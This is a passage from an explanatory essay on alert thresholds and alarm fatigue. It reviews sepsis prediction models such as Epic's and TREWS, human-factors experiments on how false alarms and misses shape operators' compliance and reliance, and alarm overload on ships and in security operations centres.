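Youden's index maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity, which is the same as setting *β* to 1. By the formula, this is the best choice only if the ratio of the harm of a miss to the harm of a false alarm equals the prior odds against the event. For sepsis in these hospitals, that means treating one missed case as being as bad as 33 false alarms. For a condition that affects one patient in 1,000, it would mean treating a miss as being as bad as 999 false alarms, even if the condition were no more dangerous. Parasuraman and Riley's complaint that designers overlook how often the event occurs applies here.

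The formula also ignores how false alarms affect later responses. Operators respond more slowly to aids that often raise false alarms, so a false alarm may delay the response to the next true alert as well as waste time. Suppose a low threshold detects 90 of 100 cases and a high one detects 70. If nurses respond in time to 80% of the true alerts from the high threshold, they reach 56 patients. To reach as many with the low threshold, they need to respond in time to about 62% of the true alerts. If they respond in time to only half, they reach 45. These figures are invented, and a designer would need real ones, because the better threshold depends on how much false alarms reduce timely responses.

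Draeger, Fleischmann-Struzek and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, reviewed 50 studies of health workers' views and found that some distrusted sepsis warnings partly because false alerts were frequent. One suggested remedy was a threshold that produces fewer alerts. Hospitals may be slow to adopt it because a death from a missed case leads to an inquiry, while the burden of false alarms is spread over many shifts.

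### The first Epic model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it before outside researchers had tested it adequately. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it.

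With the threshold at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Most of those patients had already received timely antibiotics. Only 183 had not, so roughly one flagged stay in 38 offered a chance to treat someone sooner. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, if doctors had re-examined patients every time the score exceeded 6, they would have needed to see 109 to find one who developed sepsis within four hours. Epic replied that the study had used a low threshold, which would produce more false alerts. A higher threshold would have produced fewer, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the cases.

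The model also depended on what doctors already suspected. When doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and antibiotics, and the model calculates its score from a patient record that includes those orders. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes an evaluation on 77,000 patients in which the model appeared accurate mainly because the evaluation included scores from after doctors had placed these orders. According to Dutta and colleagues, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when researchers kept only the scores from before treatment. A late alert counts as true in the PPV, although it gives the doctor no new information.

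### Six false alerts for each true one, or twenty-four

Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can train on their own patients' records, in 2022. It is clearly better than the first. Wong and colleagues compared the two in 2026 on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, with thresholds set so that each version detected 60% of the sepsis cases. Of the visits the new version flagged, 13% to 26% involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92.

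It also held up when the researchers counted only warnings that came before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when sepsis is suspected), with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that excluding scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under the main definition of sepsis. But excluding those recorded after the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so part of the model's accuracy there may still come from doctors' suspicions.

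The 60% detection rate also overstates the model's performance. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, so Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gave no usable warning for any of them, it detected about 42% of all cases.

A high AUC does not guarantee a high PPV, because AUC does not account for prevalence. Dutta and colleagues evaluated a sepsis model on the same hospital visits using three official definitions of sepsis. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 1.2% of visits counted as sepsis, and the model had an AUC of 0.94 but a PPV of only 7%. Under the definition used to train the model, 2.9% of visits counted as sepsis, and the AUC fell to 0.89 while the PPV rose to 11%.

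The results also depend on what researchers count as one case. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) analysed the same 31,951 hospital stays in two ways. The data came from three hospitals near Boston, where the model ran without showing its scores to staff. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the stays, and the threshold was 25, which Epic recommended as a starting point.

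| | Per hospital stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | about 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

In the first analysis, the researchers counted each stay once. They used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient never developed it, the highest score from the whole stay. In the second analysis, they checked each patient every hour, took the highest score from the past two hours, and asked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

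If a patient without sepsis stays above the threshold for ten hours, the first analysis counts one false alert and the second counts about ten. If another patient triggers alerts on Monday and develops sepsis on Thursday, the first analysis discards Monday's alerts, while the second counts them as false. The first analysis also selects scores according to when sepsis later began, which nobody knows at the time. Short stays also make the model look better, because half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, which gave the model little time to flag them wrongly.

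Whether it is better to count false alerts per stay or per prediction depends on how the hospital delivers the alerts. A count per stay is close to what the staff see if the software adds a patient to a watch list once, but a count per prediction is closer if it sends a message whenever the score is high. A vendor who quotes six false alerts for each true one and a nurse who complains of twenty or more may therefore be describing the same software.

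The low PPV per prediction is well supported, since Wong and colleagues found 2% to 4% for sepsis within four hours and 3% to 5% within twelve. The AUC of 0.62 is less well supported, because Wong and colleagues found AUCs per prediction between 0.75 and 0.86 for the four-hour window. The hospitals in their study had trained the model on local patients, but the Boston hospitals had not. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated the AUC separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. This method leaves out any accuracy the model gains by predicting higher risk in the first hours, when most sepsis begins, which may explain some of the gap.

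Hospitals can't assume that another hospital's threshold will work for them. The model detected 60% of cases with a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital's own threshold may also stop working well over time, as the surge in sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19 showed.

### Silencing repeated alerts

A few patients cause many of the false alerts, so one way to reduce the number of alerts is to silence further ones about a patient for some hours after the first. When Wong and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the number of alerts fell greatly but the PPV remained low. They conclude that silencing can reduce the workload without making the alerts more accurate.

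Tuttle and colleagues found that the same eight-hour rule could also do harm, lowering the AUC in their per-prediction analysis from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than guessing. Suppose a patient triggers an alert at noon and develops sepsis at nine in the evening. The noon alert counts as false because the sepsis began more than eight hours later. The rule then blocks any alert until eight in the evening, including correct ones at three or five o'clock. Patients who are about to develop sepsis often trigger early alerts like this, so the rule tends to block correct alerts for the patients who most need them.

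The AUC may overstate the harm. A nurse who checked the patient at noon might watch him more closely all afternoon, in which case the "false" alert helped. But if she found nothing and stopped watching him closely, the lack of further alerts would be dangerous. Hospitals could let a sharp rise in the score override the rule, though neither study tested this.

### Waiting, confirming and abstaining

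Two other sepsis systems reduce false alerts by changing when they give a warning. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, waits for a sign that an organ is failing before it alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that its developers added this delay at one hospital after clinicians asked for changes. The system also takes into account long-term illnesses that can look like sepsis.

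Waiting works partly by raising the prevalence, because sepsis is more common among patients with failing organs than among all patients. If 5% of a group have the condition instead of 1%, software with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% has a PPV of 49% instead of 15%. The real gain is usually smaller, because among sicker patients it is harder to tell those with sepsis from those without it. In Dutta and colleagues' study, the AUC per prediction was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care. Waiting also uses up some of the time that an early warning is meant to provide.

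After a TREWS alert, a clinician records whether the patient seems to have sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, the system screened 469,419 visits and generated 31,591 alerts. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases. This is a much better balance between false alerts and missed cases than Epic's model achieved in any of the studies above, but a clinician's confirmation is a different test from applying a definition to the records afterwards. *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) gives the PPV of TREWS as about 27%.

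Having a clinician confirm each alert gives the developers feedback and makes someone responsible for it. It can also make the software look more accurate than it is, because a clinician who is unsure may agree with the alert. Defining sepsis from records has a similar weakness. Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they had had a culture and antibiotics, so a doctor who orders both in response to a false alert can make it look true. The studies by Tuttle and Dutta avoided this by hiding the scores from staff.

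The other system, COMPOSER, can abstain by giving "indeterminate" instead of a risk score when a patient is too unlike the cases the model has already seen. It measures that fit with a method called conformal prediction. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs of 0.925 to 0.953 in intensive care and 0.938 to 0.945 in emergency departments, from records of 515,720 patients.

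Abstention improves the PPV if the cases it removes contain a higher share of false alerts than the rest. In the example with 90 true alerts and 495 false ones, suppose the software abstains on 200 of them, 10 of which are true. The PPV of the remaining alerts rises from 15% to 21%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%. The PPV and sensitivity of such a system are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often it abstained and what happened to those patients. Staff also need to be able to tell "indeterminate" from "low risk", or they could take the absence of an alert as reassurance about patients the model cannot judge.

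### Do the alerts help patients?

A sepsis alert with many false alarms could still save lives. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis software. Only three measured how the software affected care: a before-and-after study of a deep-learning alert, a cohort study of TREWS at several hospitals, and a randomised trial at one hospital in Thailand. All three reported better treatment, and two also reported better patient outcomes.

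The Thai trial has the strongest design because it used random assignment. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% under standard care. The alert probably caused the difference, though faster antibiotics do not by themselves show that more patients survived. The TREWS study did not assign patients at random. If patients do better when a clinician responds quickly to their alert, the quick response may be the reason, but their sepsis may also have been easier to recognise or their ward may have had more staff.

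Before-and-after studies can mislead even when nothing else about the care changes. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 100 sepsis patients die in a year. The next year, an alert leads doctors to diagnose 50 more patients with mild sepsis, one of whom dies. The death rate falls from 20% to 14%, even if the alert saved no one. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to a study that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's first model. The benefits reported for COMPOSER may well be better supported, but a before-and-after comparison alone can't establish them, since the same design gave an impressive result for Epic's model, which did badly in other tests.

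TREWS seems to have kept clinicians' attention. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) cites a figure that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, whereas clinicians evaluated 89% of TREWS alerts, though acknowledging an alert and evaluating it are different actions. The commentary gives much of the credit to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS, but notes that the two systems also differed in their data, their definition of sepsis and the support they had from hospitals. Clinicians also had good reason to keep opening TREWS alerts, because they found sepsis in more than a third of those they evaluated.

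## How operators respond to false alarms and missed events

How an operator responds to a decision aid depends on which kind of error it makes. A nurse who has had many false alarms has reason to doubt the next alert, while one whose aid has missed several cases has reason to doubt that her patients are fine when she gets no alert.

In papers from 2001 and 2004, Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, built a model on this difference. Compliance, or acting on an alert, should rise and fall with the PPV, while reliance, or carrying on with other work while the aid is silent, should rise and fall with the NPV. The two should also be independent, because the NPV has no bearing on whether an alert is true, and the PPV has no bearing on whether a silence is safe.

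Lowering the alert threshold usually lowers the positive predictive value (PPV) and raises the negative predictive value (NPV). According to the model, a nurse should then answer alerts less readily but feel freer to leave her patients unwatched between them. If false alarms also make her doubt that her patients are fine when there is no alert, a low threshold does more harm than its designers expect.

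### When it is rational to ignore an alarm

Let *B* be the net benefit of acting on a true alert and *C* the cost of acting on a false one, both compared with doing nothing. If the operator knows nothing about an alert except the PPV, her expected gain from acting on it is

PPV × *B* − (1 − PPV) × *C*

She should therefore act when

PPV > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

This is the designer's threshold rule applied to the operator. If the benefit of reaching a deteriorating patient in time is again 20 times the harm of a wasted trip, the nurse should answer alerts with a PPV above about 5%. She should answer sepsis alerts that are right 15% of the time and ignore those that are right 2% of the time, even though one in 50 of the ignored alerts will be real.

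The operator may put different numbers into the rule than the designer did. An alert brings less benefit if she already knows about the patient. With Epic's first sepsis model, only one flagged stay in 38 offered a chance to treat someone sooner. If only those alerts bring any benefit, the relevant PPV is 2.6%, which is below the 5% line. The burden of responding also changes during a shift. Checking on a patient interrupts little when the ward is quiet, but during a resuscitation it takes a nurse away from urgent work, so she can be right to answer one alert and ignore an identical one an hour later.

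Operators can often check an alert before acting on it. If a check always reveals the truth and takes time and effort worth *k*, the expected gain from checking first is PPV × *B* − *k*. Checking first is better than ignoring the alert if the PPV is above *k*/*B*, and better than acting at once if the PPV is below 1 − *k*/*C*. Suppose that calling an emergency team brings a gain of 100 if the alert is true and a loss of 20 if it is false, while looking at the patient takes time and effort worth 2. A nurse who cannot look first should call the team whenever the PPV is above 17%, but one who can should look first whenever the PPV is between 2% and 90%. Easy checks make it worth responding to alerts with a much lower PPV, but even a perfectly rational operator will then act more slowly on an unreliable aid.

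### An aid with 32 false alarms and an aid with 32 misses

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested Meyer's model on 32 undergraduates who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to hold a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when the gauge's value left an allowed range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800. The gauge was deliberately hard to read and required mental arithmetic. After 20 practice trials, each student completed 80 30-second trials, and the value left its range in half of them.

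One group had no aid, and the others had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The students knew whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it made. After each trial, the screen showed whether they had responded correctly. Each imperfect aid was right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%).

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
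| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| PPV | – | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| NPV | – | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Response to a true alarm | 0.91 s | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Detection score (*d*′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The response time for the group without an aid comes from the matching trials, in which no alarm sounded. The detection score measures how well people told failures from normal readings, and 0 means they were guessing.

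Misses did not affect compliance. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its few alarms as quickly as students with the perfect aid did. They compensated for its misses by watching the gauge, and reported 95% of the failures it missed.

False alarms mostly delayed responses. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still reported 93% of the failures it signalled, but they took four times as long as students with the perfect aid and nearly twice as long as students with no aid. They were probably checking the gauge each time, though they still reported a failure after 35% of the false alarms.

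According to Meyer's model, students with the false-alarm-prone aid should at least have relied fully on its silence, because it never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues tested this by measuring joystick errors in the first few seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. A student who relied on the aid would ignore the gauge and track the target well. Tracking error averaged 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid and 182 with the miss-prone aid, though this difference could be due to chance. On trials with no failure or alarm, tracking was clearly worse with the false-alarm-prone aid than with the perfect one. The technical report lists an error of 131 for the perfect aid and 98 for no aid, but it also says the perfect aid helped, so the two numbers are probably swapped. Either way, students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked much worse than both groups.

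Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms reduce reliance as well as compliance. They suggest that the frequent alarms disrupted the students' attention, or that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole aid. The students may also have watched the gauge between alarms to prepare for the next one, since almost half the alarms were false and each took mental arithmetic to check. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students responded more slowly, but the students might have been slower still without this preparation. The experiment is good evidence that false alarms take attention away from other work between alarms, but weaker evidence that the students distrusted the aid when it was silent.

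Each group had only about eight people, and the researchers dropped one student from the miss-prone group for very poor tracking. Failures were also far more common than most events that real aids are designed to detect. The false-alarm-prone aid had a PPV of 56%, higher than that of either Epic model or TREWS.

### Where pilots looked after an alert

An earlier experiment recorded eye movements to find out what people do during the delay. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone, search for targets and watch gauges for ten system failures. One imperfect aid made three false alarms and one miss, and another made three misses and one false alarm.

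When an alert sounded while the pilots were inspecting a target, they first looked at the gauges after 4.5 seconds with a perfect aid, 4.0 seconds with the miss-prone aid and 16 seconds with the false-alarm-prone aid. Pilots without an aid first looked 19 seconds after a failure began, only slightly later than those with the false-alarm-prone aid. The researchers infer that pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid then examined the gauges for about another 7.5 seconds before they responded.

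During these busy periods, pilots detected 92% of failures without an aid, 58% with the miss-prone aid and 42% with the false-alarm-prone aid. When they were less busy, pilots in all four groups detected every failure. Each pilot faced only a handful of failures, but the results suggest that a poor aid does the most harm when the operator is busy, which is when designers most want it to help.

The false-alarm-prone aid also did little to reduce the pilots' monitoring. In quieter periods, pilots using it spent 11.3% of their time looking at the gauges, compared with 13.0% for pilots with no aid and 5.7% for those with the perfect aid. The false-alarm-prone aid missed only one failure, so its users could have looked away much more often. As in Dixon's experiment, false alarms seem to have affected what people did while the aid was silent.

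### Do false alarms make people doubt the silences?

Each aid in Dixon's experiment had either a perfect PPV or a perfect NPV. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler's *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (2012) tested aids that made both kinds of error. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers. Before each grid appeared, a red cue predicted that it contained a 3 or a green cue predicted that it did not. For two of the four groups, the green cues were right 90% of the time, while the red cues were right 75% of the time for one group and 95% for the other. For the other two groups, the red and green figures were swapped. The students also did some trials without cues, so the researchers could measure how much each cue changed the students' willingness to report a 3.

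The accuracy of the green cues had no detectable effect on compliance with the red ones. But students relied on the green cues only when the red cues were right 95% of the time, and not when they were right 75% of the time, even though the green cues were equally accurate for both groups.

The students could see both kinds of cue and received feedback after every trial, so this result is hard to explain by false alarms being easier to notice than misses, though they may be in everyday work. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people fear missing a threat more than raising a false alarm, so any sign of unreliability makes them stop accepting cues that indicate no threat. All four groups did worse than they would have by simply following the cues.

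More recent work supports the independence of compliance and reliance. In *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined the results of earlier experiments and found that compliance rose with the PPV and reliance rose with the NPV. People also checked the aid's output more often when it was less reliable. In a further experiment, 125 people each used one of five imperfect aids to search images for threats while tracking a target. They adjusted their responses to alarms according to the PPV and to silences according to the NPV, as Meyer's model predicts.

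The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Dixon and colleagues inferred reliance from joystick errors, which interruptions can also cause. Wiczorek and colleagues measured changes in people's willingness to report a threat, while Schuler counted how often people acted on the aid's output without checking it. None of these studies found that misses made people less willing to comply with alerts. False alarms reduced reliance in two small experiments and probably in the eye-tracking study, but not in Schuler's larger one. The effect therefore probably depends on the task.

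Under the rational rule, a person acts on every alert if the PPV is above a certain level and on none if it is below. In Schuler's combined results, compliance instead rose gradually with the PPV. People may be responding to a share of alerts that roughly matches the share they expect to be true, but a group of perfectly rational people with different costs and benefits would also produce a gradual rise.

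### How one bad aid affects trust in others

Most operators use several aids at once. System-wide trust theory proposes that people judge these aids partly as a group, so errors by one reduce trust in the rest. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) applies the theory to a simulated aviation task and describes the effects of false alarms and misses on compliance and reliance as contagious.

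Suppose a ward has five detectors. Four of them each send 10 alerts a day, half of which are true, and the fifth sends 60, of which only three are true. A nurse who judged each detector separately would expect half the alerts from the first four to be true. If she judged them all together, she would expect only 23 out of 100 to be true. If alerts are worth answering only when more than 30% of them are true, she would then ignore all five detectors instead of just the fifth. The fifth detector would influence her judgement the most because it sends the most alerts.

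It makes sense for operators to judge aids together if the aids share a sensor, since a fault in the sensor would affect them all. Nurses will also find it hard to judge detectors separately if every alert makes the same sound and they can't tell which detector sent it. A hospital that adds a poor detector to a ward should therefore measure responses to the existing alerts as well as to the new ones.

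### Is an aid that is right less than 70% of the time worse than none?

In a 2007 review of experiments, Wickens and Dixon estimated that an aid does more harm than good if it is right less than about 70% of the time. A bad aid does harm because operators don't ignore it completely. Its alarms interrupt them, they spend time checking those alarms, and they sometimes follow its wrong advice. In Dixon's experiment, for example, students with the false-alarm-prone aid detected failures less well than those with no aid.

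Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, re-examined the estimate for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Their more formal analysis of 12 studies put the break-even point at 65%, close to the original estimate. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so an aid that is right only half the time might still be useful. They also found no reliable relationship between an aid's PPV and how much it helped.

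In these reviews, reliability means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly gives no alert. This number can be very misleading when events are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, the screening software whose alerts were true only 15% of the time is right in about 95% of all cases, while software that never sent an alert would be right in 99%.

Rein and colleagues faced this problem when they evaluated the FAA's Conflict Probe, a program that predicts which aircraft will come too close to each other. When they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that were never going to meet and for which the program correctly gave no alert, its reliability was above 72%, the top of the confidence interval. When they counted none of these pairs, it was below 39%, the bottom of the interval. The program could therefore pass or fail depending on how many such pairs they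 included.

More recent experiments partly support the estimate. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found that aids that were 85% or 96% accurate improved people's signal detection, while one that was 60% accurate did not. This is consistent with a break-even point between 60% and 85%, although an aid that fails to help does not necessarily do harm.

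In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), students judged whether shapes were closer to a circle or an ellipse. They worked alone, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, or with one that was right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. In the first experiment, where students used one aid per session, the poor aid made them slower than working alone but did not significantly reduce their accuracy. In the second, which mixed the aids at random, the good aid made students more accurate on difficult shapes but not on easy ones, and they were still fastest when they worked alone.

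These results suggest that the break-even point depends on how well the operator does without help. An aid that is right 80% of the time is little help with shapes that people can already classify at a glance. A poor aid may also slow people down, which a measure of accuracy would miss. Zhang and colleagues did not test any aid between 50% and 82%, so their study can't show whether 70% is the right figure. They also excluded from the first experiment four people who were usually wrong on difficult shapes when the good aid was wrong, which may make bad advice look less harmful than it is.

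### Pilots and controllers who did not stop responding

False alarms do not always do more harm than misses. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports an experiment in which student pilots did a tracking task while watching a display for aircraft on a collision course. In each set of 80 aircraft, twelve pilots had an alert that made 10 false alarms and 10 misses, and another twelve had one that made 16 false alarms and 4 misses. The group with more false alarms and fewer misses was much better at telling conflicts from safe passes, with a detection score of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and tracked more accurately.

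This result is compatible with Meyer's model. The extra false alarms lowered the PPV only from 78% to about 70%, while the drop in misses raised the NPV from 71% to over 80%. The pilots therefore had good reason to rely more on the system's silences and little reason to comply less with its alerts. But Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain how much detection improved, and they warn that the benefit may not extend to systems with a PPV well below 50%.

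The strongest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from working air traffic controllers. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. These alerts warn that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. Overall, 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond to them late, and aircraft were no more likely to come too close. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

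The PPV of these alerts was 53%, almost the same as the 56% in Dixon's experiment, where false alarms quadrupled the students' response times. The effort of checking an alert probably explains much of the difference. A student had to look away from the joystick task and do mental arithmetic, whereas a controller watches the radar screen as part of the job and often already knows whether the two aircraft are a problem.

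This knowledge also makes the alert's average accuracy less important. At a PPV of 53%, an alert is slightly more likely to be true than false. Suppose the controller also has separate radar evidence that is nine times as likely if there is a conflict as if there is not. Together, the alert and the radar evidence raise the probability of a conflict to 91%. If the radar evidence points just as strongly the other way, the probability falls to 11%. An experienced controller can therefore dismiss many false alerts without becoming slower to respond to true ones.

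Whether an operator should act on an alert also depends on the stakes. At a PPV of 53%, it is rational to act unless responding to a false alarm does more harm than responding to a true alert does good. Turning an aircraft unnecessarily does far less harm than a collision, so a controller should respond to such alerts even with no other information. The stakes were lower for the students in Dixon's experiment, who were playing for small bonuses and had been told to give the joystick task equal priority.

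However, the study doesn't show that the controllers trusted the alerts. If controllers usually act before an alert sounds, their response times mostly reflect how well they watch the radar, and would change little even if they stopped paying attention to the alerts. Five facilities are also too few to rule out other explanations, such as better staffing at those with more false alerts.

Some air traffic systems have a much lower PPV. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 91% of low-altitude warnings and 62% of conflict alerts at US en-route facilities were nuisance alerts. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months were false. It suggests that such alerts could lead controllers to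 ignore other alarms that make the same sound, as system-wide trust theory would predict.

A nurse with eight patients is in some ways closer to Dixon's students than to the controllers, because she usually has to leave one patient to check on another. An intensive care nurse who is already at the bedside when the alarm sounds can check it at a glance, so false alarms should slow her response less than they slow the other nurse's.

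## Information overload from too many alerts and approval requests

An aid can send more alerts than its operator has time to check, even if it makes no mistakes. Suppose software sends a nurse 60 alerts an hour and each takes two minutes to check. An hour's alerts would then need 120 minutes of work, so at least half go unchecked, however accurate they are. If *n* alerts arrive per hour and each takes *t* minutes, an operator with *m* minutes per hour to spend on them can check at most this share:

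*m* / (*n* × *t*)

A nurse with other work to do might have 15 minutes an hour for alerts, in which case she could check one in eight.

The formula does not include the PPV, so a more accurate model reduces the overload only if it sends fewer alerts or makes each one quicker to check. Lowering the alert threshold detects more deteriorating patients, but it also produces more alerts, and a nurse who no longer has time to check them all may reach fewer of those patients.

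Alerts also arrive unevenly, so a queue forms well before they fill the hour. Suppose they arrive at random, and the length of a check varies randomly (with an exponential distribution) around an average of *t* minutes. Queueing theory then gives the average wait before the nurse starts on an alert:

wait = *t* × *u* / (1 − *u*)

where *u* is the share of her time that alerts take up. The table applies this to two-minute checks by a nurse who has no other work.

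| Alerts per hour | Share of time taken up | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |

At 27 alerts an hour, the nurse can in principle check every one, but the average patient waits 18 minutes. Two more alerts an hour would triple that wait. A new detector can therefore cause long delays on a busy ward even if it causes no trouble on a quiet one.

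### What operators do with alerts they cannot check

Some operators acknowledge alerts without reading them. Others check a sample, leave alerts for later, silence them or switch off the source. *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), by the ship inspection and certification company Lloyd's Register, describes several of these habits during one cruise ship's departure. A watchkeeper was observed silencing 34 of 42 alarms as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The alarm system recorded 106 alarms over the same period. Some of the other 64 sounded at the same time as another alarm, and nobody noticed them. Others made no sound because the watchkeeper had silenced them earlier without acknowledging them, which stopped them from signalling again. Silencing a nuisance alarm on such a system can therefore hide a later, real one.

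Checking only a sample of alerts can work well if the operator has a good way to choose them. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and interviewed 21. In the survey, 47% said they used an alert's severity rating to process it, and 58% used their knowledge of what is normal on the network. If ten of an hour's 60 alerts are urgent and the rating puts those ten at the top, an analyst who has time for 30 and starts at the top will see all ten. The rating stops helping when most alerts are rated at the highest severity.

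Analysts can also pass the overload on to customers. Some interviewees who worked for companies that monitor other organisations' networks said analysts there reported almost anything suspicious, for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. The customer's staff then had to sort through the reports. Another analyst, describing the alerts from a detection rule that fires constantly, said "nobody's got the time to review all of them".

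*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of research on devices that patients wear on the ward, found 48 studies that examined alerting. Thirty reported mostly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Hospital staff ignored alarms, including some that could have indicated deterioration, and sometimes disabled or avoided them because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. The number of studies reporting negative effects suggests that the problem is common, but it does not show how large the effects were.

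Operators can behave this way without distrusting the aid. A busy nurse, for example, may dismiss alerts she believes are true. But overload affects trust indirectly, because she learns nothing about the aid from alerts she never checks.

Distrust can reduce alert fatigue. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff described less fatigue from alerts of little use because they did not rely on them. If a hospital surveys its nurses and finds little alert fatigue, the system may be good, or the nurses may have stopped relying on it.

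Overload and distrust can look the same from outside. In 2013, attackers stole customers' credit card data from Target, a US retailer. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new detection tool raised an alarm about the malware, and that Target's security team in Bangalore passed it to the team in Minneapolis, which took no action. Security staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have doubted the alarm. The team may also have had too many other alarms to deal with, which would call for a different remedy.

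### Alarm counts from ships and security centres

The most detailed counts come from ships. Lloyd's Register analysed more than 40 million alarm-related events from 11 vessels over more than 2,000 days for *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026). One large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour, or one every 34 seconds, and another averaged 77. MarineLink's *Research Shows Alarm Overload is Undermining Safety at Sea* (2026) reports that fewer than half of the ships stayed under 30 an hour. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, almost eight per second, which is more than any crew could read or act on.

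Engineering officers estimated 22 alarms an hour on the busiest of these cruise ships, about a fifth of the true figure. They may have counted a repeating alarm as one problem, or stopped noticing some alarms. In either case, a company that relied on its crew's estimates would greatly underestimate the number of alarms.

The alarms also disrupt the crew's sleep. Some ships leave the engine room unattended at night so that engineers can rest, and an alarm wakes them if something goes wrong. On these ships, alarms interrupted about 63% of typical rest periods between 10 pm and 6 am. The sample was only eleven ships, and cruise ships, which had the highest rates, may differ from cargo ships. But MarineLink's *Alarm Fatigue Taskforce Established* (2024) cites an earlier Lloyd's Register report that found bridge alarms per hour in open sea had nearly tripled in almost two decades.

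Security centres receive far more alerts, though software handles most of them before a person looks. Yang, Iyer and Wang obtained four years of network alerts, from 2018 to 2022, from the security team of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. There were 115 million, or about 79,000 a day. Spending two minutes on each would have occupied about 480 full-time analysts. The centre recorded 11 successful attacks over the same period, about one for every 10 million alerts.

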